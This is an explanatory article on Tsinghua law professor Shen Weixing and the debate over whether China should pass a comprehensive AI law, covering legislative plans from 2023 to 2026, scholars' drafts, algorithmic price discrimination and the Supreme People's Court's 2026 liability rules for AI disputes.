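# Shen Weixing on whether and how China should legislate on AI

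## Who is Shen Weixing, and where does China's AI law stand?

Shen Weixing (申卫星) is a scholar of civil law at Tsinghua University in Beijing, a former dean of its law school and the director of its Institute for Studies on AI and Law. In the 2020s he has written and spoken about whether China should pass a comprehensive AI law, a single national statute that sets general rules for AI across sectors. China has no such law and relies on separate rules, which are narrower laws, regulations and judicial documents that each deal with one technology, use or problem. It also has a good deal of soft law, which consists of non-binding norms such as government opinions, voluntary technical standards and industry pledges. The government put a draft AI law on its yearly agenda in 2023, stopped listing it by name in 2025, and in 2026 began to promise "comprehensive legislation" instead.

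### From property law to AI

Shen studied law at Jilin University and earned his doctorate at the China University of Political Science and Law. He moved to Tsinghua in 2003 and became a full professor there in 2008, according to his law school page, Tsinghua University's *SHEN Weixing* (2020). He first specialised in property and contract law, particularly the "right of expectation", the legal position of a buyer who has the goods while the seller keeps title until the last payment. He did research in Cologne, in Freiburg and at Harvard, and some of his work appeared in German.

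Many of Shen's publications concern laws that China had not yet enacted. He wrote on the principles for a law on organ donation in 2005, on mental health legislation in 2010, on a housing security law in 2010 and 2011, and on a health care law in 2015. In May 2016 he lectured on the draft General Provisions of the Civil Law at the Capital University of Economics and Business (CUEB). According to CUEB (2016), he argued that brain death should be the legal standard of death and that civil law should promote the development of the person as well as the economy. He had spent about two decades arguing about what Chinese statutes should contain before he turned to AI.

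He was vice dean at the time of that lecture. Tsinghua University's *SHEN Weixing*, a second biography on the site of its AI governance institute, dates his deanship to 2016–2022. Tsinghua's pages on the deans before and after him are consistent with those years. His predecessor served until July 2016, and his successor started in July 2022, according to *ZHOU Guangquan*.

His AI positions are mostly academic. Tsinghua's governance institute, 清华大学人工智能国际治理研究院, lists him as its chief expert on AI laws and regulations. He is a vice president of the China Cyber and Information Law Society and of the China Health Law Society, according to Digital Law Journal's *Weixing Shen*. OxCAIGG's *Professor Weixing Shen*, a profile from an Oxford University commission on AI governance, also lists a master's programme in computational law, a commissioner's seat in China's Artificial Intelligence Industry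 Alliance, and leadership of a national research project on AI tools for civil and commercial courts. It still calls him dean, so some of its other entries may also be out of date.

### Three advisory tasks, one unnamed author

The most specific account of advice to lawmakers comes from a book chapter of about 2021. Shen and Liu, in *China’s Normative Systems for Responsible AI*, report that "the author" did three things:

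- made suggestions on the strategy for AI legislation at a consultation session of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), the national political advisory body, in December 2020;
- undertook a project for the Ministry of Science and Technology in 2021, called Research on Major Legislative Issues of AI;
- took part in research on facial recognition legislation for the legislative affairs body of the NPC Standing Committee, the permanent body of China's national legislature, which reviews and passes most laws.

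The chapter has two authors, Shen and Yun Liu, so the singular leaves open which of them did this work. They don't use the singular consistently, since elsewhere in the chapter they write of "the authors' research group". Xinhua's *China's political advisors discuss AI ethical rules, laws* (2020) reports that eleven advisers spoke at the 2020 session on 23 December and nearly 60 more commented online, but it names only the chairman, Wang Yang. Shen was dean at the time, which makes him a likely invitee, but this is weak evidence.

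It is also unclear which suggestions were Shen's, because Xinhua attributes them to the group. Participants in the session called for separate laws in areas such as face recognition, speech synthesis and autonomous driving, and for more research on property rights in data.

### How China makes a law

Many Chinese laws begin in a ministry. Each year the State Council, China's cabinet, publishes a legislative work plan listing the laws and regulations it intends to prepare or study. The 2025 plan also sets out the steps a draft must go through. According to the cabinet's General Office, 国务院办公厅 (2025), the drafting department consults widely and negotiates with any other department whose duties the draft affects. If the draft changes the division of powers between agencies, or creates licences, subsidies or tax breaks, the departments responsible for those matters must agree. The Ministry of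 Justice then reviews the draft, mediates disputes and can send it back if it is defective. The State Council then submits the bill to the Standing Committee, which normally considers it at three sessions before voting.

The negotiating stage could be long for an AI law. Shen and Liu name the science ministry, the Cyberspace Administration (the internet regulator) and the Standing Committee's legislative staff as the main bodies that had been answering legislators' proposals for such a law, and these are only the bodies with an obvious stake.

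Only the legislature can make a law in the strict sense (法律). The State Council can issue an administrative regulation (行政法规), such as the interim regulation on drone flights, without a vote in the legislature, but it ranks below a law and must not contradict one. A ministry rule (部门规章) ranks lower still and is issued by one or more ministries or agencies. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI are ministry rules, as Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences noted in *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*, a July 2026 interview in the newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报). Zhi wants parts of them, such as the requirements on algorithm filing and safety assessment, made into law in due course to give them more authority.

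The Supreme People's Court instructs judges on how to apply existing statutes, but does not pass statutes itself. It issued such instructions in July 2021 for civil cases about facial recognition, and again in its Opinions of 7 September 2026 on disputes involving AI.

### From a named bill to "comprehensive legislation"

The idea of a general AI statute predates the current boom. In 2017 the State Council's development plan for AI set 2025 as the date for an initial body of AI laws and regulations and 2030 for a more complete one. Deputies to the National People's Congress proposed AI laws under various titles in 2018, 2019 and 2021. According to Shen and Liu, officials responded by treating the subject as a research project that had not reached the legislative agenda. In its plan for 2020, the Standing Committee asked only for attention to the legal issues of AI, blockchain and gene editing.

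That changed in June 2023, when the State Council, 国务院, included a "draft Artificial Intelligence Law", 人工智能法草案, in the annex to its plan for the year. The annex first lists 17 numbered bills for submission to the Standing Committee and names the department drafting each one. The AI law appears in the long unnumbered passage that follows, under the heading 预备提请全国人大常委会审议, "in preparation for submission to the NPC Standing Committee for review". That passage doesn't name a drafting department for any bill.

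Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported that the 2024 plan listed the "Draft Artificial Intelligence Law" as a preparatory project for the second year in a row.

The 2025 plan, dated 4 May, no longer names an AI law among its 16 bills due for submission or the 25 in preparation. Instead, a paragraph on science, education and culture ends with the sentence 推进人工智能健康发展立法工作, "advance legislative work for the healthy development of AI". The published text is marked as abridged, so the law is only known to be missing from the public version, although that version does name 41 other bills. Under the plan, departments are also to keep studying projects that are not on the list, so a bill's removal does not end work on it.

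The wording became more ambitious a few months into 2026. On 9 March the Standing Committee's annual report promised to strengthen research on legislation in AI and other fields, according to 环球时报 (2026), the Chinese edition of the Global Times. Three days later the justice minister, He Rong, similarly said China would accelerate its research, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). The State Council and the Standing Committee both released their plans on 11 May.

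Legal Daily printed the AI passages from both. The State Council's passage begins with a call to "improve AI governance and speed up comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI" (完善人工智能治理，加快推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法). It also calls for faster work on laws covering data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity and supply-chain security, and on rules for the most important uses of AI. The State Council is therefore working on general legislation and separate rules at the same time.

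The Standing Committee was more guarded. It approved its plan in principle on 24 December 2025 and revised it on 20 April 2026 (全国人大常委会, 2026). For projects on the healthy development of AI and similar matters, the bodies concerned are to 抓紧开展调研和起草工作, "press ahead with research and drafting", and the committee will 视情安排审议, "arrange review as circumstances warrant". Zhi reads this as placing AI in the plan's preparatory tier.

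It is hard to say how much "comprehensive legislation" commits anyone to. The word 立法 can mean either lawmaking or the laws it produces, and Chinese does not mark the plural, so 综合性立法 could be one statute or a package of several. The 2023 entry did not have this ambiguity because it named a specific draft law. In May, a vice minister of justice, Wu Zeng, softened the phrase further by promising to 加快研究推进, or speed up *studying and* advancing, the legislation, according to 环球网's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*.

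The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, has since sounded the most eager. At a press conference on 31 July 2026, its spokesman, Jiang Yi, reportedly said that it 将加快人工智能法的立法进程, "will speed up the legislative process for the AI law". That would bring the named law back, but the evidence for such a change of policy is thin. The sentence appears in 钛媒体's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*, a short item that credits the Securities Times. IT之家's report of the same event, *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), mentions the law in its headline, but its text covers innovation and risk monitoring.

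On 3 November another official of the agency, Wang Ruomeng, returned to the broader wording and added an adjective. The agency now planned to 加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法, "speed up foundational, comprehensive AI legislation", to build the main framework of a system of AI laws and regulations. Wang also promised faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and major uses. China still had no dedicated national AI law, according to the report in the business magazine Caixin (财新), *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Wang's statement appears to be the latest official word on the subject as of early December 2026.

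### What a place in the plan is worth

In June 2023, some of the press treated the listing as a timetable. Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) said the draft would go to the Standing Committee that year, while Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) called the timeline unclear. More than three years later, the Standing Committee's plan still puts AI legislation at the research and drafting stage.

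Other bills show how loose the plans are. The State Council listed a social assistance law among the 17 bills due for submission in 2023 and again among the 16 due in 2025. In May 2026 it was still a draft on the legislature's agenda, according to Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026). The bill was in the upper tier, and two ministries were assigned to write it. A telecommunications law and a consumption tax law were in the preparatory tier in both 2023 and 2025.

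A healthcare security law shows roughly how bills advance in these documents. It was in preparation in 2023, due for submission in 2025 and on the legislators' own agenda in 2026. The AI law, by contrast, had moved backward by 2025, from a named draft to a general intention. The 2026 wording partly reverses that. A numbered entry with a drafting department beside it, or a date for a first review by the Standing Committee, would be a clearer sign of progress.

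Officials have also given reasons for not hurrying. In July 2024 Wang Hongyu, who headed the research office of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, set out a phased approach in a speech summarised by the newsletter Geopolitechs. Courts and lawmakers would first interpret existing rules more broadly. Local governments or the State Council would be authorised to regulate particular uses, as had happened with connected vehicles, and short, quick laws or amendments would deal with the most urgent problems. A general AI law would cover only issues common to the whole field. The newsletter's author concluded that enactment was at least two to three years away, a forecast that has held so far.

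The local part of that approach is under way. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an October article in the state magazine Outlook (瞭望), presents local AI legislation as exploratory work for later rules on AI safety. Zhi gave no date for the unified law but expects it to follow the separate ones, once lawmakers understand how the technology develops, how industry uses it and how well the existing rules work.

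## Does he want one comprehensive AI law or separate rules?

In their book chapter, Shen and Liu treat separate rules as a workable way to govern AI in the meantime. They list what a comprehensive AI law would need to contain and predict that China would probably pass one soon after the European Union did, but they do not call for one. A short search in Chinese and English found no statement by Shen from 2023 to 2026 on whether, when or in what form China should pass such a law, or on the State Council's plans. The chapter is therefore the main evidence of his view, though he wrote it with Liu and it is rather old. Cambridge University Press published it online on 28 October 2022, but the newest official document it discusses is a draft regulation from August 2021.

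### Soft law, hard law and timing

Shen and Liu begin with soft law, which China mainly relied on in the early years of AI. In June 2019, for example, an expert committee formed by the science ministry published eight principles for responsible AI, including fairness, respect for privacy and the prompt detection of risks. A draft guideline of November 2020 listed five types of ethical risk from AI, ranging from loss of control to unclear liability. Such documents work when companies adopt them voluntarily or write them into contracts, and when public opinion or competition hurts those that don't. A technical standard can also become binding indirectly, if a law refers to it. Soft law is attractive because it is flexible and can cover matters that statutes don't yet address.

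Hard law is a bigger commitment because everyone within a statute's scope must follow the same model. The statute fixes which activities it covers, who supervises them, what safety measures they need, what rights people have and who is liable. Legislators are, in the chapter's words, "selecting a definitive model of governance for society", and to choose well they need to understand the technology's past and present and have a sound idea of where it is going.

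That is difficult with AI. Developers differ widely in technical ability, the technology changes fast, and laws take a long time to make and revise. A law passed early may soon be obsolete. But without one, disruptive products raise problems that the law does not clearly address. The argument resembles the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to control before its effects are known and hard to change afterwards. Shen and Liu worry more about people being left without clear rules than about the technology becoming entrenched.

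They propose to resolve the dilemma by applying China's existing laws more broadly. They concede that any law is out of date from the day it is enacted, but say that codes written in general terms can often be applied to new technologies and business models. If so, waiting for an AI law does less harm than the dilemma implies. The same reasoning weakens the case for waiting, though the chapter doesn't discuss this. If a general civil code can cover new technology, a general AI law might be able to as well. The case for waiting then depends largely on how detailed the AI law would be.

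### Four places to look for AI law

To show that China already governs AI, Shen and Liu sort its rules under four headings:

- **Data.** The Cybersecurity Law, the Civil Code, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law apply to AI developers who handle data. A developer who processes personal information needs a legal basis for doing so, must assess risks in advance in certain cases, and must report leaks. People can ask to see, correct or delete their information.
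- **Algorithms.** The chapter looks for transparency, fairness, controllability and accountability. People can demand an explanation of an automated decision that seriously affects them, and can refuse a decision made by automated means alone. The Product Quality Law makes producers strictly liable for unreasonable risks.
- **Platforms.** E-commerce, antitrust and unfair-competition rules limit how online platforms use algorithms against customers and rivals.
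- **Application scenarios.** Some uses have rules of their own. Self-driving cars must pass closed-road tests before they go on the market, and need a driver ready to take over when tested on open roads. Food-delivery platforms must not judge couriers by the "strictest algorithm".

Rules for particular scenarios either just spell out what a general law already means in one field or create new rights and duties. Shen and Liu take the spread of these rules as a sign that risks differ from field to field. They write that, without a comprehensive law, special rules or guidance on specific issues are a way to balance development and security.

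The framework shows that AI is subject to the law. It is less useful for finding the rule that governs a given case, because its headings overlap. For instance, pricing algorithms appear under both algorithms and platforms, and the chapter puts the travel-booking rules under platforms, though they could as easily be classed under a scenario.

### A shop that charges regular customers more

An online shop might sell the same kettle to a new customer for 100 yuan and to a returning one for 120 because its algorithm predicts that the returning customer won't compare prices. Chinese speakers call this 大数据杀熟, roughly "using big data to fleece regulars". It is Shen and Liu's main example of algorithmic bias, and at least five sets of rules are relevant to it.

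| Rule | What it requires | Does it cover the shop? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | Automated decisions must not produce unreasonable differences in price or other terms | Yes, if the algorithm uses personal information |
| Rules on recommendation algorithms, Article 21 | Sellers must not use algorithms to set unreasonable price differences based on preferences or buying habits | Yes, if it uses such an algorithm |
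| E-Commerce Law, Article 18 | Personalised search results must come with options not based on the customer's traits | Only indirectly, since the article does not mention prices |
| Antitrust guidelines for platforms, Article 17 | A dominant firm must not vary prices by ability to pay or habits without good reason | Only if it dominates its market |
| Interim rules on online travel, Article 15 | Operators must not set unfair terms based on tourists' records and preferences | No, unless it also sells travel |

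Some of the chapter's references need correcting. It cites Article 21 of the Personal Information Protection Law on pricing, but that article covers contractors who process data for someone else. The ban on unfair pricing is in Article 24. For recommendation algorithms, the chapter uses the 2021 draft, where the ban was in Article 18. It is in Article 21 of the final rules, which took effect in March 2022. The chapter also says the E-Commerce Law prohibits this kind of price discrimination, but the relevant article is about search results and supports that claim only on a broad reading.

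So the shop is probably breaking the law if the price difference is "unreasonable", but that word is hard to apply. Many shops give first-time buyers a discount, and the antitrust guidelines accept time-limited offers to new users as a possible justification. The text of the Personal Information Protection Law has no such exception. When Shen and Liu wrote, e-commerce companies still disagreed about whether charging older users more was algorithmic bias, although public opinion was turning against the practice.

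The rules have not settled the matter. In *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, an article in Guangming Daily, Fang Jianzhong (2026) says the 2022 algorithm rules were an attempt to regulate the practice. Four years later, the practice was still prominent enough for the Supreme People's Court to include it in its Opinions on AI disputes.

A single AI law could define "unreasonable" for all sectors and say which agency takes the lead. At present the internet regulator coordinates the protection of personal information, while the market regulator enforces the e-commerce and antitrust rules. Shen and Liu would want a comprehensive law to include a record of the types of AI risk and mechanisms for identifying and resolving them. In the shop's case, the law might list unfair pricing as a known risk, require the shop to test its algorithm for it, and give customers a quick way to get their money back.

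However, none of this strictly requires an AI law. The legislature could add a definition to Article 24, and the customer has the same complaint whether a neural network or a clerk set the price. The case for new legislation is stronger for copyright. As Fang points out, the court's Opinions provide no uniform answer on whether AI output can be protected by copyright, or whether training a model on other people's works infringes their rights. Existing law has not adequately covered these questions, although an amended copyright law might.

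### Two routes and a prediction

The chapter ends with two routes open to China, the EU and the United States. One is "foresighted legal design", in which lawmakers wait until the basic uses of AI have taken shape, then predict the risks and set legal rules within which the technology can develop quickly. The other is to "wait and see", giving more weight to the benefits of the technology and leaving the market to find and correct the risks. Shen and Liu don't say which they prefer, and their comments on what a comprehensive law should contain are hypothetical.

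China's practice fits neither route well. The country has regulated algorithms, facial recognition and delivery apps one at a time, rather than leaving them to the market or designing a general law first. Most of the chapter describes this approach, so it is odd that the conclusion doesn't include it as an option.

Shen and Liu expected that once the EU passed its AI Act, then a proposal, China was likely to enact similar legislation "shortly thereafter". The European Parliament adopted the act in March 2024, according to HKU's webinar announcement *Will the EU's AI Act Have a 'Brussels Effect' on China?* (2024). More than two and a half years later, China still has no such law, so they were wrong about the timing, and any law China does pass may not resemble the EU's.

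Two other expectations have proved more accurate. The chapter says that local legislatures can try out comprehensive laws of their own even without a national bill, and it cites a draft from Shenzhen. The city's legislature passed that law on 30 August 2022, and it took effect on 1 November. The *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022) mainly promotes the industry, with chapters on research, infrastructure and new uses, but it also has a chapter on governance.

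Shen and Liu also thought that better rules on data, algorithms, platforms and particular scenarios would give AI governance a broad and effective basis. The government's current legislative plans divide the subject in a similar way, but many Chinese scholars do too, so the similarity is not evidence that Shen influenced the plans.

### What he has said since, and the scholars' drafts

The search found only one later statement, a state television interview about the Supreme People's Court Opinions, 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026). Shen does not mention a comprehensive law in it, but he twice traces what the court did to the Civil Code. He says the injunctions protecting people's likeness, voice and other personal rights are not new, because the code already provides for them. On accidents involving assisted driving, he cites Article 1172, under which each party pays according to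 its share of responsibility, or equally if the shares can't be determined.

This again follows the chapter's method of applying an old code to new technology. It is little evidence of whether he wants a new statute, because judges have to work with the laws they have. The Supreme People's Court (2026), in *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, gives the lack of a dedicated AI law as a reason for making full use of existing laws.

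Other academics have gone further and written the law themselves. There are at least three such projects:

- A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences produced a model law in August 2023, which DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) gives in translation. Version 2.0 followed on 16 April 2024, this time from several institutes and universities. According to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), it would require licences only for AI activities on a "negative list" and simple registration for the rest.
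- A group including Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law and Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law wrote a scholars' draft. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) dates it to 16 March 2024. The translators' introduction to Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* says that it would allow the use of copyrighted works for training in most cases and protect content made with AI assistance.
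- Four Zhejiang institutions, including Zhejiang University's Guanghua Law School, released a draft in October 2026. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026) reports that it takes up training on illustrators' work, liability for false chatbot answers, and how victims of face-swapped videos can gather evidence.

The search found nothing that connects Shen with any of these drafts. He may still have had a part in them, because some had large drafting groups that consulted widely. The government has not published a draft of its own, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

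### Sector by sector, or a general law soon

By 2024 the mainstream academic view in China was that AI legislation should speed up, according to the editors' note to *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, a symposium by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues (2024). The editors added that the legislation's aims, structure and specific rules were still in dispute. The symposium's contributors may have influenced the editors' view of the mainstream, since Yang and Zhang had just written a draft law.

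Zhi Zhenfeng would start with separate rules, which is closer to the chapter's position. He gives three reasons in the July 2026 interview with Legal Daily. First, small, quick laws have worked so far. Second, AI is used in such different ways that sector rules can be more precise, while a law that tries to cover everything risks becoming a set of empty principles. Third, court cases, local laws and pilot schemes will provide the experience needed for a unified law later. In Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), Yao Xu recommends something similar, "moving fast in small steps", because the wider effects of a new technology may take a decade to show.

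Zhi's position is weakest on when lawmakers should stop waiting. His condition that they first understand how AI develops is close to Shen and Liu's demand for a sound idea of its future direction. Because AI changes every few months, that condition could never be met. Zhi can reply that work continues in the meantime. The legislature has already added AI provisions to the amended Cybersecurity Law, so even binding national legislation can proceed piece by piece.

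Shi Jianzhong, a vice president of China University of Political Science and Law, has pressed China to legislate faster. MLex's *Chinese legal scholar calls for AI Law to boost development* (2024) reports that he told a Shanghai conference China needs a law to promote AI, not merely regulate it, at a time when the international environment was holding back its ambitions. In a Legal Daily article of 24 December 2025, he again called for China to advance AI legislation, according to MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025).

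If the law is mainly promotional, there is less reason to worry about it becoming outdated, because an outdated subsidy wastes money, whereas an outdated prohibition can block a whole line of products. But Zhi also wants legislation to put innovation first, so he and Shi disagree more about the form it should take than about its purpose. Zhi would remove particular obstacles, above all the lack of clear rules on who owns training data, who may trade it and who shares the proceeds.

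Li Shuguang, the law dean at Tianjin University, gave a more recent reason to hurry at a forum on 20 September 2026. He said that AI had grown from a tool for processing information into a system that acts in the world, and that China should speed up work on a "basic law" for it (*专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题*, 2026). He wants AI agents to have identities, authorisations, activity records and controls. Agents are harder to regulate sector by sector than the kettle seller's prices, because one agent may book a trip, move money and sign a contract in the same afternoon. A defender of separate rules could still answer that a regulation on agents would be enough, since China regulated generative AI without a general statute.

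Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, argues that scattered rules without a common purpose leave gaps in some places and regulate twice in others, so China needs a dedicated AI law built around trust. Businesses seem to agree about the duplication. Scholars told Caixin that the Zhejiang draft responds to companies' complaints about repeated compliance work, too many preliminary procedures and heavy burdens on small firms. Duplication is the best practical argument against the chapter's approach, and the pricing example supports it. But a new law would only help if it replaced or coordinated the old rules, rather than giving the kettle seller a sixth set to read.

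Zhang Linghan's proposal lies between the two camps. *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (Zhang 2024) favours a law in the style of "general provisions", with the rest of the system completed step by step. China made its Civil Code in much this way, passing the General Provisions in 2017 and the whole code in 2020. Dai Xin of Peking University, interviewed alongside Zhi, also thinks the law should concentrate on a framework, setting out which values everyone in the industry must attend to and which body decides what, by which procedure.

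A short law of this kind would ease the timing dilemma, since legislators would fix only what they expect to last. But it would also be the most open to Zhi's criticism that such a law would be empty. Another general duty of fairness would add little for the customer with the 120-yuan kettle, who can already rely on Article 24. Dai's second item, a clear statement of who decides, would help that customer more because it would establish where to complain.

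## How does he weigh development against safety?

In their chapter, Shen and Liu treat promoting AI and governing its risks as separate tasks, and they write mainly about the second. Shen later connected the two, presenting safety rules as a way to help the industry grow, both in Paris in 2025 and on state television in 2026. In his known statements, he never names a risk that would justify slowing AI down.

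### Two tasks

In the chapter, Shen and Liu argue for development partly on historical grounds. China missed the industrial revolutions of steam and electricity, and most of the one that began in the 1950s with atomic energy and computers. They write that with AI, China can "stand at the same starting line" as everyone else. They also expect AI to strengthen the economy, raise people's well-being and improve public administration.

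Their case for caution is shorter. They argue that because AI does things on people's behalf, it could be abused or get out of control while the technology and society are "not yet mature". They call development measures and risk governance "two dimensions with large differences", and leave development measures aside. They don't explain what should happen when the two conflict.

The chapter uses "loss of control" broadly. It cites a draft guideline from November 2020 that applies the term to AI that goes beyond what its developers, designers and deployers planned, understood and could control. That could cover a system that resists being switched off, but the chapter gives more ordinary examples, including self-driving cars and automated investment advice, where similar algorithms may all sell at once. In 2018 guidance, the central bank and other regulators told financial institutions to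 step in manually when this disrupts the market, and to adjust or stop the AI.

Shen and Liu also note that the damage from a data security failure is hard to repair, and that Chinese law therefore requires companies to look for such risks in advance. So they don't rely on lawsuits alone, but their chapter mostly describes precautions that regulators had already taken and doesn't propose new ones.

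### Paris, February 2025

On 11 February 2025, Shen spoke at an official Chinese side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The organiser was a network of Chinese research institutions that represents the country in talks with foreign AI safety institutes. Guangming Online's *“人工智能技术及其应用进展”专题边会在巴黎举行*, which a Sina account reposted in June 2026, summarises what each speaker said.

In the question session, Shen said that balancing safety and development had been a constant concern in drafting China's laws. He thought the purpose of attending to safety was to create an environment that favours innovation and development, and that safety should not become an excuse for sacrificing development.

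He was more concrete in his talk, saying that China's AI legislation needs to define AI, include the basic principles of AI law, and set up mechanisms for self-regulation, risk management, transparency and redress that match graded levels of risk. This list is fuller than the chapter's and is his clearest known statement since the chapter on what AI legislation should contain. It is unclear whether he wants one statute, because he too used the ambiguous word 立法.

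Grading implies that riskier systems would face heavier duties, but the summary includes no grades or examples, and it doesn't indicate whether developers of the riskiest systems would have to wait for permission. Two foreign speakers were more specific about severe risks. Duncan Cass-Beggs, of the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, said that managing extreme risks, such as losing control of frontier AI, depends on coordination between the countries that have the technology, while deepfakes are more a matter for each country. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted powerful systems to pass a safety review before deployment, as medicines and nuclear facilities must. The summary records no reply from Shen to either.

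A brief news search found no other speech by Shen on AI safety, but it was too narrow to rule one out.

### "The greatest insecurity"

Shen discussed this balance most fully in an interview on the television programme News 1+1 about the Supreme People's Court Opinions. 央视新闻 published a written account of the interview in reported speech. The account is probably incomplete, because the programme's post of 7 September 2026 advertised a discussion of how lower courts should apply the Opinions and which legal problems remain, and the account has no answers on either.

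Asked how the law could keep up with AI without hindering it, Shen said the most contentious issue in drafting had been a widespread worry that rules might hold back technology and industry. He thought the court had handled this well. He said that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity (不发展是最大的不安全), and he compared making rules to putting a seat belt on development, because an industry can only grow fast once the rules are clear.

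Neither phrase is unique to Shen. The scientist Gong Ke used almost the same words about insecurity the following month, in Caixin's *对话龚克* (2026), where he argued that demands for absolute safety should not halt AI. Fang also compared the court's role to a seat belt. Shen's formula therefore reflects a common Chinese view of AI policy, but it gives little indication of how he would decide a hard case.

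His account of the drafting is plausible, though other accounts put the disagreement elsewhere. According to Liu Yan (2026), in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, said that views differed widely on the two copyright questions the Opinions leave open, AI output and model training. The training dispute did involve fears for the industry. An Ranran (2026) reports in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* that some participants argued developers could not afford to seek permission from so many scattered copyright owners.

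The court's adjudication committee, the senior judges who reviewed the draft, wanted to curb the profit motive of AI developers and providers and make them take more responsibility for safety, according to *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an article in the court's newspaper, People's Court Daily. But Shen's remarks about balance put more weight on the relief that the Opinions give to developers.

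### Four rules and the court's text

Shen sums up the rule on digital likenesses as "you can use them, but you need authorisation". That is close to Article 4 of the Supreme People's Court's published Opinions, which lets people sue anyone who, without their consent, makes and uses a recognisable digital version of them or trains a model on their voice to imitate it. Even with consent, the use must respect the law and public morals. Close relatives can also sue over digital versions of the dead, a protection the drafters added at the adjudication committee's request.

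Shen considers injunctions issued before trial the best remedy for violations of personal rights, since AI makes these violations easy to commit and quick to spread, and a final judgment often comes too late. A court can act against harm that is under way or about to happen. Si Yanli, a court official, gave the example of someone whose face has been put into a fake sexual video. The victim must have evidence of this and show that delay would cause damage that is hard to repair. The court can then order the user to stop and the platform or AI company to take the necessary measures. Shen adds that such protection must not go beyond what is necessary, so that platforms have room to develop.

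Under fault liability, a party pays for harm only if it was at fault. Shen says that innovators will therefore not constantly face blame. People's Daily (2026) gives the same reason for the rule, saying that too much liability at an early stage could discourage innovation.

However, his summary, "no fault, no liability", is too broad. Article 3 makes fault the default unless a law expressly provides for no-fault liability, where even a careful party pays, or presumed fault, where a party must prove that it was careful. Sun Haoliang (2026), in *规则转译*, points out that physical AI products such as self-driving cars come under product liability. A carmaker may have to pay for harm caused by a defective sensor even if its engineers were careful. Generative AI is different because it mainly produces information. If a chatbot spontaneously accuses a real person of an invented crime, Article 7 makes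 its provider liable for failing to act promptly after that person complains.

Shen calls the rule for open-source software "open source is exempt" (开源免责). His reasons are that the software is free, that others can build on it, and that its developers cannot control what happens to it afterwards. The drafters give similar reasons, but the exemption is narrower than his phrase suggests. Judges must consider the licence's type and restrictions, the developer's safety measures and how much the developer disclosed, and then grant an "appropriate" exemption. People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) summarises this as weighing all the factors and exempting where suitable. Fang describes it as reducing or apportioning liability under certain conditions.

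A full exemption is possible in one situation. If a developer gives away some of the code modules needed to build AI software and publicly explains their functions and safety risks, a court *may* find it not liable when someone else uses them to infringe a right. The provision refers to "some code modules" (部分代码模块), so it is unclear whether it would cover a company that releases a complete model. Such a company might have to rely on the general test.

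These details matter because the seat-belt argument depends on clear rules. Under Article 3, judges assess fault by considering how autonomous, transparent and potentially dangerous the system is, what its developer did to prevent harm, and what its user could foresee and control. These factors are sensible, but a company can't easily work out its liability from them. Fang thinks both the test for fault and the limits of the exemptions still need to be more workable.

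### A crash with assisted driving

Shen describes the rule for cars with assisted driving as 人机共担, "shared between human and machine". Under this rule, the driver may have to share the cost with the car's maker or seller, but only in certain circumstances.

Suppose a car with assisted driving hits a pedestrian, who suffers losses of 900,000 yuan. The driver was looking at a phone, and the system may have failed to recognise the pedestrian because of a defect. Assume there is no insurance and the pedestrian did nothing wrong.

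| What the court finds | Driver's final share | Maker's final share |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was at fault and the car had no defect | 900,000 yuan | Nothing |
| Both contributed, the driver twice as much | 600,000 yuan | 300,000 yuan |
| Both contributed, but the court can't determine the shares | 450,000 yuan | 450,000 yuan |
| A defect alone caused the crash | Nothing | 900,000 yuan |

Shen is referring to the two middle rows when he cites Article 1172 of the Civil Code. The Opinions apply Article 1172 when a defect in the car and the driver's fault together cause the same harm, according to An's second article, *读懂最高法新规* (2026). An assisted-driving function alone does not bring the carmaker into the case.

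As the drafters say, suing both parties helps victims when the driver and the insurer can't pay in full, but the help is limited because each party owes only its own share. If the driver were bankrupt, a pedestrian in the second row would receive just 300,000 yuan.

Proving the defect is likely to be the hardest part. Some systems hand control back to the driver a second before impact, and the driver has been responsible for the car throughout. Liu Xi (2026) explains in *“临危甩锅”成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台* that even then, the maker may now have to pay if a defect contributed to the crash. The maker usually holds the data that would show whether one did, so the Opinions allow courts to demand complete driving records from it.

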